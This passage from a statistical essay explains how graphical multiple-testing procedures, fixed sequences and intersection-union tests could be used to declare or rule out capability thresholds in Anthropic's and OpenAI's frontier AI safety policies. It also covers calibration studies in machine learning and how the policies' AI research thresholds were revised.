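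If B's p-value were 0.20, the evaluators would still declare A and C crossed, while a fixed sequence in the order A, B, C would stop at B. The graph can also detect fewer crossings than the sequence. If the p-values for B and C were 0.04 and 0.03, the evaluators would declare all three crossed using the sequence but only A using the graph, because neither value is below 0.025.

The table compares the chances of detecting each crossing, assuming independent tests with normally distributed statistics. In the first column of results, the model has crossed only A, and A's test has power of 0.80 at the 0.05 level. In the other two columns, the model has crossed all three thresholds, with power of 0.99 for A and 0.80 for B and C.

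| Procedure | A, when the model has crossed only A | B, when it has crossed all three | C, when it has crossed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Fixed sequence A, B, C | 80% | 79% | 63% |
| Holm | 64% | 77% | 77% |

The graphical procedure performs close to the best procedure in every column. It improves on Holm's procedure mainly at the gate, because it tests A at the full alpha, and on the fixed sequence mainly for whichever higher threshold would have been tested last.

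### Older procedures as graphs

Bonferroni's procedure is a graph with no arrows, so when evaluators reject a null, its share of alpha doesn't pass to any other null. The fixed sequence is a chain in which the first null starts with all of alpha, the others start with none, and an arrow of weight 1 leads from each null to the next. If the evaluators fail to reject the first null, no alpha passes to the second.

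The fallback procedure has the same chain of arrows, but every null starts with its own share of alpha. The last null has no outgoing arrow, so its alpha goes unused after the evaluators reject that null. They can reuse this alpha by adding an arrow of weight 1 from the last null back to the first, which lets them test the first null again at a higher alpha if they failed to reject it earlier.

In the graph for Holm's procedure, all nulls have equal shares of alpha, and a rejected null's share is split equally among the others. With four nulls at alpha 0.05, each share is 0.0125 and each arrow has a weight of 1/3. When the evaluators reject one null, each of the other three gets a third of the rejected null's share and has 0.0125 + 0.0042 = 0.0167, which is Holm's second cutoff. The new weight on each arrow is (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) / (1 − 1/3 × 1/3) = 1/2. The three remaining nulls therefore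 form the graph for Holm's procedure with three nulls.

Parallel gates are also easy to draw. The two lower thresholds start with an alpha of 0.025 each and have arrows only to the higher thresholds. A serial gate is harder to draw, because no alpha should reach the higher thresholds until the evaluators have rejected both lower nulls. The arrows between the two lower thresholds can each have a weight of, say, 0.998, and the arrows from each lower threshold to each higher one a weight of 0.001. After the first rejection, the higher thresholds have only 0.000025 each, but the arrow from the remaining lower threshold to each higher one now has a weight of (0.001 + 0.998 × 0.001) / (1 − 0.998 × 0.998) = 0.5. If the evaluators reject that null too, almost all of the alpha reaches the higher thresholds, split equally between them.

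### Why the graph controls the error rate

A graphical procedure is a quick way to carry out closed testing, in which evaluators reject a null only after rejecting every intersection that includes it. Here, they test each intersection with a weighted Bonferroni test, rejecting it if any member's p-value is at or below that member's cutoff. The cutoffs in an intersection add up to at most alpha. To find them, the evaluators use the update rules to remove every null outside the intersection from the original graph, regardless of the p-values. The cutoffs are the shares of alpha left on the remaining nulls.

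The early-warning example has three nulls and therefore seven intersections, counting each null by itself:

| Intersection | Cutoffs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A 0.05 | A's p-value is 0.02 |
| A and B | A 0.05 | A's p-value is 0.02 |
| A and C | A 0.05 | A's p-value is 0.02 |
| A | A 0.05 | A's p-value is 0.02 |
| B and C | B 0.025, C 0.025 | C's p-value is 0.01 |
| B | B 0.05 | B's p-value is 0.04 |
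| C | C 0.05 | C's p-value is 0.01 |

To reject B's null, the evaluators have to reject all four intersections that include B. Only "below both B and C" depends on C's result, so they need C before they can declare B crossed.

With the graph, they reach the same result in three steps. For six thresholds, they need at most six rejections, without writing out the 63 intersections. The shortcut relies on a condition called monotonicity, which means that removing nulls from the graph never lowers the cutoffs of those that remain. Suppose B's p-value is at or below its cutoff in the full graph. B's cutoff in any smaller intersection is at least as high, so its p-value is low enough there too. The evaluators can therefore reject at once every intersection that includes B. The remaining intersections are those of the graph without B.

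Closed testing without monotonicity can show that a model has crossed at least one threshold without showing which one. Suppose the evaluators set the cutoffs by hand and gave B 0.025 in the intersection of all three nulls but only 0.015 in the intersection of B and C. If B's p-value were 0.02 and the other two were large, they could reject the claim that the model is below all three thresholds, but not the claim that it is below both B and C. Graphs always satisfy monotonicity because the update only adds alpha to the remaining nulls.

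Monotonicity is also one of the two conditions in Goeman and Solari's sequential rejection principle. Graphical procedures meet the other condition as well, because once the evaluators have rejected every false null, the significance levels assigned to the true nulls add up to at most alpha.

If B and C are both defined as harder versions of A, those definitions determine part of the graph. A model below A is also below B and C, so the first four rows of the table are the same claim, and all of alpha can go to A in each. The only remaining choice is how to test "below both B and C".

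Hochberg's procedure could replace the weighted Bonferroni test for that row. It works from the largest p-value down. With two nulls, it rejects both if the larger p-value is at most 0.05. Otherwise, it rejects only the null with the smaller p-value, if that value is at most 0.025. With p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, the evaluators could declare B and C crossed, which the graph does not allow. However, the FDA warns that Hochberg's procedure controls the error rate only under certain assumptions. It is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but can fail when results are negatively correlated. Scores from the same model probably tend to rise and fall together, but evaluators would need evidence of this before relying on the procedure.

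### Choosing the arrows

The graph for two areas with two thresholds each shows how much the arrows matter. Suppose the lower thresholds in biology and cybersecurity each start with a significance level of 0.025. Each lower threshold passes its whole share to the higher threshold in the same area, and each higher threshold passes its whole share to the lower threshold in the other area. The p-values for the lower and higher thresholds are 0.01 and 0.02 in biology, and 0.04 and 0.045 in cybersecurity.

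The evaluators reject the lower and then the higher biology null, each at 0.025. That alpha then passes to the lower cybersecurity threshold, raising its level to 0.05. They reject its null, which has a p-value of 0.04, and then reject the last null, which has a p-value of 0.045, also at 0.05. They declare all four thresholds crossed. Holm's procedure would stop after the first rejection because the second-smallest p-value, 0.02, is above 0.0167.

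Now suppose half of each lower threshold's share goes instead to the higher threshold in its own area and half to the lower threshold in the other area. After the first rejection, the higher biology threshold has 0.0125 and the lower cybersecurity threshold has 0.0375. Their p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 are both too high, so testing ends with one declaration instead of four. The second graph would do better if the higher biology threshold had a p-value of 0.30 and the lower cybersecurity threshold had one of 0.03, because only the second graph would then declare the lower cybersecurity threshold crossed.

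Gates's complaint about fixed sequences therefore also applies to graphs. A graph requires choosing more numbers than a sequence has positions, so a developer that does not fix those numbers in advance has more ways to favour the result it wants.

Evaluators can calculate the numbers instead of choosing them by eye. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) describes an earlier method in which researchers first find the initial shares that give the best chance of at least one rejection. For each null, they then suppose it has been rejected, find the best shares for the remaining nulls, and set the arrows to match. Like choosing the best fixed sequence, this method requires guesses about the true effects.

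### Drug trials and software

The FDA has accepted graphical methods for years. Its final guidance of October 2022 explains them with diagrams of the fixed-sequence and Holm procedures, and shows how to update a graph after each rejection. The guidance is not binding, and in most cases it doesn't recommend one method over another. It advises drug companies to choose the most powerful method that suits the trial and controls the error rate, and to do so before the trial produces results.

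Even so, companies often use a simpler fixed sequence. According to *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials*, this is natural when the strength of the doses or the timing of the endpoints dictates an order, but many companies do it by default when nothing does, because it is easy to explain and carry out. AI developers who have to explain their methods to regulators and the public may be tempted to do the same.

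Several free R programs do the calculations. gMCP has a desktop editor for drawing graphs, and gMCPShiny offers a similar tool in a web browser. graphicalMCP, now at version 0.3.0, is for people who prefer to write code. Le and colleagues have built graphMTP, in which users draw nodes and arrows on a canvas, enter p-values, and see the shares move after each rejection. It also handles trials whose data are analysed more than once.

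graphMTP saves the design and the history of submitted tests, including the share, cutoff, p-value and decision each time. An AI developer could publish a file like this before testing a model and another one afterwards, so that outsiders could see whether it had kept to its plan. The first file would need a trustworthy date, which the program alone cannot prove.

graphMTP does not prevent every mistake. The initial shares can add up to as much as 1, so users who want a 5% error rate have to check that the total is no more than 0.05. One button rejects any null they select without checking its p-value, so that they can explore what would happen next. Le and colleagues found that the underlying code rounds some shares below 0.00001 upwards, which would increase the total alpha, so they made graphMTP refuse such updates. Shares this small can appear in the graph for a serial gate, for example.

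### Calibrating machine-learning systems

Machine-learning researchers already use fixed sequences and graphs for a different purpose: choosing a trained model's settings before people use it, such as how confident it must be before it gives an answer. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treat this choice as a multiple testing problem. For each possible setting, the null hypothesis is that the system makes errors more often than some limit. Rejecting the null certifies the setting as reliable, so a false rejection means certifying a setting whose error rate is above the limit.

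If the procedure controls the familywise error rate, then with high probability every certified setting is reliable. Users can then pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data, without weakening the guarantee.

One experiment used a model that gives each of 80 kinds of object a probability of being in a photograph, and the system lists those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff tends to give a longer list with more mistakes. The researchers wanted at most 20% of listed objects to be wrong on average, with at most a 10% chance of certifying a cutoff that broke this limit. They tested 1,001 cutoffs on 4,000 photographs. Under Bonferroni's procedure, they would have to run each test at a significance level of about 0.0001. With a fixed sequence, they could start at the highest cutoff and work down, testing each one at the full 0.10 until the first failure.

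Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed sequences had much more power than Bonferroni's procedure across their experiments. They also propose starting at several points along the list and dividing the error budget among them. With 20 starting points and a budget of 0.10, each sequence gets 0.005, and a failure in one does not stop the others. This helps when neighbouring settings give similar results but nobody knows in advance where the reliable ones are.

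One study used a graphical procedure to tune a system with two settings, one for recognising images unlike those it was trained on and one for deciding how many labels to give an ordinary image. Each setting had 1,001 possible values, which gave about a million combinations. The goal was to turn away at most 5% of ordinary images and, when the system gave an answer, to leave out the correct label at most 1% of the time. The study used 8,000 images to choose the settings and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The graphical procedure chose settings that broke a limit 10% of the time, exactly the maximum error rate allowed. Bonferroni's procedure usually has an error rate far below the maximum, so it wastes data that could have certified better settings.

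Angelopoulos and colleagues published the work in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) applied the method to AI in wireless networks, where a setting might control how fairly a system divides capacity among users.

These results are encouraging for evaluators of capability thresholds, but the two problems differ in ways that favour calibration. In calibration, a user needs only one good setting, so it matters little if the sequence stops before certifying them all, whereas a developer that stops early may miss a threshold that has its own safeguards. Calibration also has thousands of easily collected data points, while a single task at the highest threshold may take a skilled person 160 hours. Finally, neighbouring settings usually have similar error rates, so success at one suggests the next will also succeed, but thresholds in biology and cybersecurity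 may not be related in this way.

Later work on calibration could help evaluators choose an order. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes Pareto testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers split their data in two. They use the first part to discard settings that are worse than another in every respect and to rank the rest from most to least likely to be reliable. They then run a fixed-sequence test in that order on the second part. The guarantee holds because the data used to choose the order are separate from the data used to compute the p-values.

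Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on a system that schedules wireless traffic, with limits on the average delay for two classes of users. When they controlled only the first delay, the second exceeded its limit in 83% of 100 runs, and the first exceeded its limit in 87% when they controlled only the second. Pareto testing controlled both delays.

They note that the ranking can be imprecise when the first part of the data is small. A newer version therefore starts from a graph of what researchers already believe, for example that longer and more detailed prompts make a language model more reliable. Such beliefs often order only some of the settings, much as evaluators may know that one biology threshold is harder than another but not how either compares with a cybersecurity threshold.

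AI evaluators could split their tasks in the same way. Bonferroni's procedure needs 57 tasks for each of four thresholds to have 80% power against a model that succeeds on 70% of them. Evaluators could instead use 20 of each threshold's 57 tasks to choose an order and the other 37 for a fixed sequence, which would still have 80% power at every step they reached.

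## Thresholds defined with "and" and "or"

Each threshold on the invented ladder is a single claim, such as "at least 24 hours". Many thresholds in real policies join several claims with "and" or "or". The word used determines whether evaluators have to split alpha among the parts to show that a threshold has been crossed, and the answer is the opposite when they try to rule the threshold out.

### Showing both parts, or at least one

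Suppose a threshold applies to models that can both find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks. The null hypothesis is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. Evaluators test each ability at the full 0.05 level and declare the threshold crossed only if both tests succeed. If the model lacks an ability, they can make a false declaration only if the test for that ability wrongly succeeds. The chance of that is at most 5%, however the two tests are related.

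Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The standard reference is Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), a report that became a journal article in 1982. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a few items to decide whether to accept the whole batch, which often has to meet several standards at once. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* give the example of upholstery fabric, which might have to be both strong and hard to set alight.

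The test is often stricter than it needs to be. If a model falls just short of both abilities and the tests are independent, the chance of a false declaration is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. It approaches 5% only when the model clearly has one ability and just misses the other. Power is also lower, as in a fixed sequence, because both tests have to succeed. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) describes a method that recovers some of that power without raising the maximum error rate. It applies to normally distributed results with known variances and correlations.

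If the threshold applies to models with A or B, the null is that the model lacks both. Evaluators need only one success, which gives them two chances to get a false positive, so they run each test at 0.025. This is a union-intersection test. The ordinary two-sided t-test is another example, because an average differs from a given value if it is higher or lower, and each direction gets half of alpha. But to show that an average lies within a range, researchers must show that it is above the lower limit and below the upper one, so both tests can use the full alpha.

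Evaluators can also show "A or B" by combining the results into one test of the null hypothesis that the model has neither ability. Suppose the p-values are 0.04 and 0.06, both above the cutoff of 0.025. They correspond to results 1.75 and 1.55 standard errors above the two thresholds. If the tests are independent, the sum of 3.3 has a standard error of √2, or 1.41, so it is 2.34 standard errors above zero and the combined p-value is 0.01. The evaluators can declare that the model has at least one of the abilities, though not which. That is enough if either ability requires the same safeguards.

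In the combined test, a very poor result on one part can cancel a strong result on the other, as with p-values of 0.99 and 0.01. The combined test also assumes that the two tests are independent. If they always gave the same result, the combined test's error rate would be about 12%.

If evaluators split alpha and get p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, they can show that a model has both abilities but not that it has at least one. If they also declare that it has at least one, they are in effect using Hochberg's procedure, whose error rate here can reach 7.5% under the worst kind of dependence.

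A compound threshold on the ladder reduces to a single claim, because one part implies the other, and evaluators can test that claim at the full 0.05 level.

### Ruling out swaps the two rules

To rule out "A and B", evaluators only have to show that the model lacks one of the abilities. The null hypothesis is that it has both. Testing each ability gives evaluators two chances to reject that hypothesis wrongly, so they have to split alpha between the two tests.

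To rule out "A or B", evaluators have to show that the model lacks both abilities. Each test can use the full alpha, because if the model has A, evaluators can clear it only by wrongly concluding that it lacks A, and the same is true of B. The same reasoning applies when a developer has to rule out all six of its thresholds.

| Threshold | To declare it crossed | To rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Show A and show B, each at 0.05 | Refute A or refute B, each at 0.025 |
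| A or B | Show A or show B, each at 0.025 | Refute A and refute B, each at 0.05 |

The two cases in the table where evaluators split alpha also meet Rubin's criterion for a correction.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Failing to rule out either condition would have been enough for that conclusion. When OpenAI declared the threshold crossed in September, it described an ability that matches the first condition.

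### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The AI research threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, combines both words. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it determines that either of two things is true. The first is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions of its own. The threshold therefore has three parts:

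- P: the models could replace the research staff at a competitive cost.
- Q: Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- R: it is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The logical form is P or (Q and R).

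Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain. An earlier version left unclear whether the doubling referred to progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that it means progress. The difference matters because researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

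Q also contains an "and". The new rate has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. If both baselines are known, the higher one sets the threshold. With baselines of 9-fold and 12-fold a year, progress would have to reach 144-fold a year.

### Testing it in both directions

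To test a threshold defined as "P or (Q and R)" with a total error rate of at most 5%, evaluators split the 5% evenly between P and "Q and R". The "and" needs no further split, so they test Q and R at 2.5% each. If the threshold has not been crossed, P is false and so is at least one of Q and R. Evaluators can then falsely declare it crossed only if they wrongly accept P or wrongly accept that other false condition. Each error has at most a 2.5% chance, so the total is at most 5%.

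To rule the threshold out, evaluators have to refute P and also refute "Q and R". They test P at 0.05. Refuting either Q or R is enough to refute "Q and R", so they test each of those at 0.025. A model can be past the threshold in two ways:

- If P is true, the evaluators can clear the model only by wrongly refuting P, which has at most a 5% chance.
- If P is false but Q and R are both true, they can clear it only by wrongly refuting Q or R. The chance is at most 2.5% for each, or 5% in total.

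The two limits are not added together, because a false clearance occurs only if there is a mistake on every route by which the model has crossed the threshold.

Some evaluators might instead divide 0.05 equally among the three parts, giving each 0.0167. This is safe but stricter than necessary. Suppose the rule-in p-values are 0.30 for P, 0.01 for Q and 0.02 for R. Evaluators using the correct procedure would declare the threshold crossed through Q and R, but those using the three-way split would not, because R's p-value is above 0.0167. For another model, suppose the rule-out p-values are 0.04 for P, 0.40 for Q and 0.01 for R. Evaluators using the correct procedure would clear the model, but those using the three-way split would not, because P's p-value is above 0.0167.

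The form of the threshold also affects which crossings are easy to detect. Suppose the tests are independent with normally distributed statistics, and each would have 80% power at 0.05. At 0.025 the power is 70%. If only P is true, evaluators have about a 70% chance of showing it, but if only Q and R are true, they have a 49% chance of showing both. Testing P at 0.01 and Q and R each at 0.04 makes the chances nearly equal, at 56% and 59%. A graph that recycles alpha would not help, because showing either side of the "or" is enough to establish that the threshold has been crossed.

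Under the same assumptions, evaluators have a 73% chance of ruling out the threshold if all three parts are false. If R is true, they have to refute Q, and the chance falls to about 56%. Evaluators who expect R to be true could assign the whole 0.05 to Q in advance and leave R untested, which would raise the chance to 64%.

P joins many claims with "and", because the models have to replace every kind of researcher on the staff. If evaluators tested ten kinds of research work separately at 0.025, with 70% power and independent results, they would show all ten only about 3% of the time. They would need almost 98% power on each test to have an 80% chance of showing all ten. To refute P, they need to find only one kind of work that the models cannot do at a competitive cost. They could name the most promising candidate beforehand and test it at the full 0.05, or test all ten at 0.005 each.

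When evaluators cannot show all of P, they may still be able to show how much of it is true. *Stepwise Hypothesis Testing with Applications in Pharmaceutical Responses* (Gauvin, 2004) applies intersection-union tests one step at a time to find the doses and times at which a drug's average concentration in the blood is above a given level. The result is a rectangular block of doses and times, with a limit on the chance that the block contains any combination below that level. The method allows measurements at different times to come from the same person. AI evaluators could look for a similar block of research work, defined by project length and the amount of guidance the model receives, within which models can replace staff.

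### "Expect" and "plausible"

Parts of Q are easy to turn into a test. With a baseline of 9-fold a year, the rule-in null is that progress is slower than 81-fold a year. Suppose a developer measures 130-fold progress, with a standard error of 0.2 on the natural-log scale. The estimate is (ln 130 − ln 81) / 0.2 = 2.37 standard errors above the threshold, so the p-value is 0.009 and the developer has shown the doubling. Measurement would be harder, because the baseline is the rate of progress in a world without significant help from AI.

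However, Q is also true if Anthropic merely expects a doubling. In November 2026, the company decided that it had crossed the threshold based on what it expected rather than what it had observed. Measurements of current progress cannot refute an expectation about the future, and two careful forecasters could look at the same data and disagree.

To make "expect" testable, a developer could replace it with a forecast from a stated method, such as "at least a 50% chance that progress over the next 12 months will be double the baseline". It could then publish the method's earlier forecasts and check how often those with a stated chance of 50% or more came true. Doublings are too rare to give much of a record, so most of the evidence would have to come from smaller predictions, such as the next model's scores. A good record on those would be only indirect evidence that the method can predict a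 doubling.

The phrase "observe or expect" adds another "or". If both halves were testable, evaluators trying to declare the threshold crossed would have to divide Q's 0.025 between an observed and a forecast doubling, at 0.0125 each. R would keep its 0.025. To rule the threshold out by refuting Q, they would have to refute both kinds of doubling, each at 0.025.

The word "plausible" causes a different problem in R. Whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling depends on the available evidence, not just on what actually caused it. Weak evidence leaves more explanations plausible, so a developer that collected almost no data on the causes of its progress could hardly deny that automation was a plausible cause.

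A developer could define "substantial" as at least half of the extra progress, and treat that share as "plausible" unless a test at 0.025 rejects it. This definition of "plausible" fits the rule-out procedure exactly, because refuting R would mean rejecting the claim that automation caused at least half. In the other direction, R would hold whenever the test did not reject that claim, so evaluators would only have to show Q. The 5% guarantee would then cover mistakes about P and Q, but not mistakes about what caused the doubling. To cover those as well, Anthropic would have to drop "plausible" and require evidence that automation was the cause.

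Such evidence could come from an experiment that randomly assigns research projects to teams with and without AI assistance. This would measure the effect on productivity, which the developer would still need to translate into the rate of AI progress. The developer would also have to separate the effect of automation from the effects of more staff and more computing power, which the policy lists as other possible causes.

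In February 2026, before it adopted this wording, Anthropic determined under the previous version of the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar threshold, the Critical level for AI self-improvement, which can also be met in either of two ways. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

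Evaluators would test each indicator at 0.025 to declare this threshold crossed, and would have to refute both, each at 0.05, to rule it out. The label "leading" means that the agent is expected to come first, but a large number of agents that are not superhuman might produce the same acceleration without it. If the acceleration did require the superhuman agent, the threshold would reduce to the first indicator, and evaluators could test that alone at 0.05.

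OpenAI's lagging indicator joins three conditions with "and": progress is five times as fast, it stays that fast for several months, and the model is the cause. OpenAI requires the model to have actually caused the improvement, while Anthropic requires only that automation be a plausible cause. Anthropic also sets the bar at a doubling and counts an expected acceleration, which OpenAI does not. These differences make OpenAI's indicator harder to meet and easier to rule out than Anthropic's "Q and R". A company whose latest generation took ten weeks could rule it out mostly by checking the dates, provided it could show that the improvement was no larger than the one from o1 to o3.

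At four weeks per generation, six months would provide only about six observations, and OpenAI could not declare the lagging indicator met until those months had passed. Until then, any declaration would depend on the leading indicator, which needs a definition of "superhuman". OpenAI could define it as producing better work than its best scientists, which is much harder than beating the typical scientist. The model and the scientists would work on a fixed set of research projects, and the judges would not know which work came from the model.

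OpenAI has not declared that any model it has released crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, the level below. The threshold's wording may change before a model reaches Critical, since OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework.

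## Whether the thresholds in frontier AI policies are ordered

A fixed sequence loses the least power when its thresholds are nested, as they are by definition on the invented ladder. Checking whether a real policy's thresholds are nested means asking whether a model could meet the higher of two successive levels in the same area without meeting the lower.

The table gives the answers for version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for the levels in its earlier version 2.2, and for OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

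| Policy and area | Lower level | Higher level | Does the higher imply the lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, chemical and biological weapons | Helps people with basic technical training with known kinds of weapon | Replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for new kinds | No |
| Anthropic 2.2, weapons | Helps people with basic technical training | Helps a moderately resourced state program | No |
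| Anthropic 2.2, AI research | Fully automates entry-level research work | Dramatically accelerates AI progress | No |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | Helps novices with known threats | Helps experts with new threats, or does the work without people | No |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Makes attacks easier to scale, by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Almost |
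| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast | Almost |

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels come closest to being ordered. A model can reach Critical in two ways, each a harder version of one of the two ways to reach High. The order isn't guaranteed, because High also requires the model to remove a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale. A model that needed enormous computing power for every attack could in principle reach Critical without doing that.

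In self-improvement, a model that makes progress five times as fast clearly has more effect than giving every researcher an assistant. A superhuman research agent might not have more effect if it cost so much to run that OpenAI could afford only a few copies. OpenAI could close both gaps by stating that any model at Critical also counts as High.

Levels in different areas are not ordered, even when they share a name. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had passed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and two months later it placed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only at High in self-improvement. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. But that warning is about later models, and a model that speeds up research today may be no help with weapons.

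Closed testing is simpler even if only some of the thresholds are ordered. If the levels are nested within OpenAI's cybersecurity and self-improvement categories but not within its weapons category, only 35 of the 63 combinations of hypotheses are distinct. If they were nested within all three, 26 would be distinct.

### Weapons thresholds for different users

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ in who uses the model and in what it can do. The lower one concerns individuals or groups with basic technical training, and the higher one concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A beginner needs patient instruction and someone to catch mistakes, while a strong team already has people who can teach and check work and lacks only the specialist. A model could therefore replace the specialist but guide beginners poorly,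 or guide beginners well without adding anything a strong team lacks.

The lack of nesting mattered under version 2.2, because Anthropic examined the higher threshold separately only if it could not rule out the lower one. If thresholds are nested, a model below the lower one is also below the higher one, so correctly ruling out the lower threshold rules out both. Without nesting, a model could be past the higher threshold but below the lower one. If the rule-out test had 80% power, evaluators would clear such a model of both thresholds 80% of the time. The 5% limit on false clearances would not prevent this, because the test checks only whether the model is below the lower threshold, and it would be.

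Such a model may be rare, but the definitions don't exclude it, so evaluators would need evidence to know that. Version 3.4 has no such shortcut. Anthropic now assesses each kind of threat separately in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

The safeguards in version 3.4 are nested even though the abilities are not. Anthropic plans protections at the higher threshold that are at least as strong as those at the lower one and cover a wider set of uses. Evaluators could use this nesting by testing which safeguards a model needs. A model needs at least the basic protections if it has crossed either threshold, so the first null hypothesis is that it is below both. It needs the wider protections if it has crossed the higher threshold, so the second null is that it is below that one. The first null implies the second, so they form a natural fixed sequence.

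Suppose the p-values are 0.30 for the lower threshold and 0.02 for the higher. Evaluators who test the lower threshold first stop there and add no safeguards. If they instead test which safeguards the model needs, they first reject the hypothesis that it is below both thresholds, because 0.02 is under 0.025. They then reject the hypothesis that it is below the higher threshold at the 0.05 level, and apply the wider protections, which include the basic ones. However, this procedure is less likely to detect a model that is past only the lower threshold, because the p-value for that threshold must be 0.025 or less. An 80% chance of detection falls to about 70%.

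### How the AI research threshold changed

Anthropic added an AI research threshold in October 2024, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy split this threshold into two levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and more efficient algorithms. Version 2.2 kept both levels.

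One level measures whether a model can do a job and the other measures how fast AI improves, so their numbering does not guarantee that they will be reached in order. A company could speed up because AI makes its senior researchers faster, without any model being able to replace a junior one. It could also automate junior work but gain little speed, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. In the same update, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it had models at that level, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

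Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now described the acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Four revisions followed in less than five months:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it was AI progress that had to double.
- Version 3.2, also in April, changed the rules on oversight and outside review.
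- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of weapon.
- Version 3.4, in July, settled what happens if AI speeds up research while overall progress stays constant or slows.

Version 3.4 addresses the case in which AI doubles the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, yet progress is no faster than before. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate, because a 9-fold gain takes two years at 3-fold a year. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has been hard to define in measurable terms.

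In version 3.4, either staff replacement or faster progress is enough to meet a single threshold, so evaluators no longer have to order them. The staff-replacement criterion is also harder to meet than the old AI R&D-4, since the models must now be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that the two routes are only loosely connected. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares Model 2, an internal model covered in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with two earlier models. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the AECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the capabilities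 of Model 2, which Anthropic may have built for internal research rather than general use.

Each revision of a threshold also changes the null hypothesis. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the models in the August report. Anthropic attributed the change to issues that had come up in discussion. Still, a developer that rewrites a threshold after seeing early results can change the conclusion, just as it could by reordering a fixed sequence. Mowshowitz expects companies to modify a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would require much stronger justification for changes made when a model may be close to crossing. Developers could ease this concern by reporting conclusions under both the old and the new wording for one round of assessments.

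### From August to November 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that the danger from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research was very low, but its evidence was already limited. Its evaluations had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to be informative. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

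A sample of 16 is too small to rule out substantial disagreement. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the staff and all had said that the model fell short, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who disagreed would be 17%. Anthropic would have needed 59 unanimous answers to bring the bound below 5%. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, but this matters less than the sample size, since the bound with 15 answers would rise only to 18%.

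Based on other evidence, including its own evaluations, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it fully, and so could not assume that staff replacement would come first.

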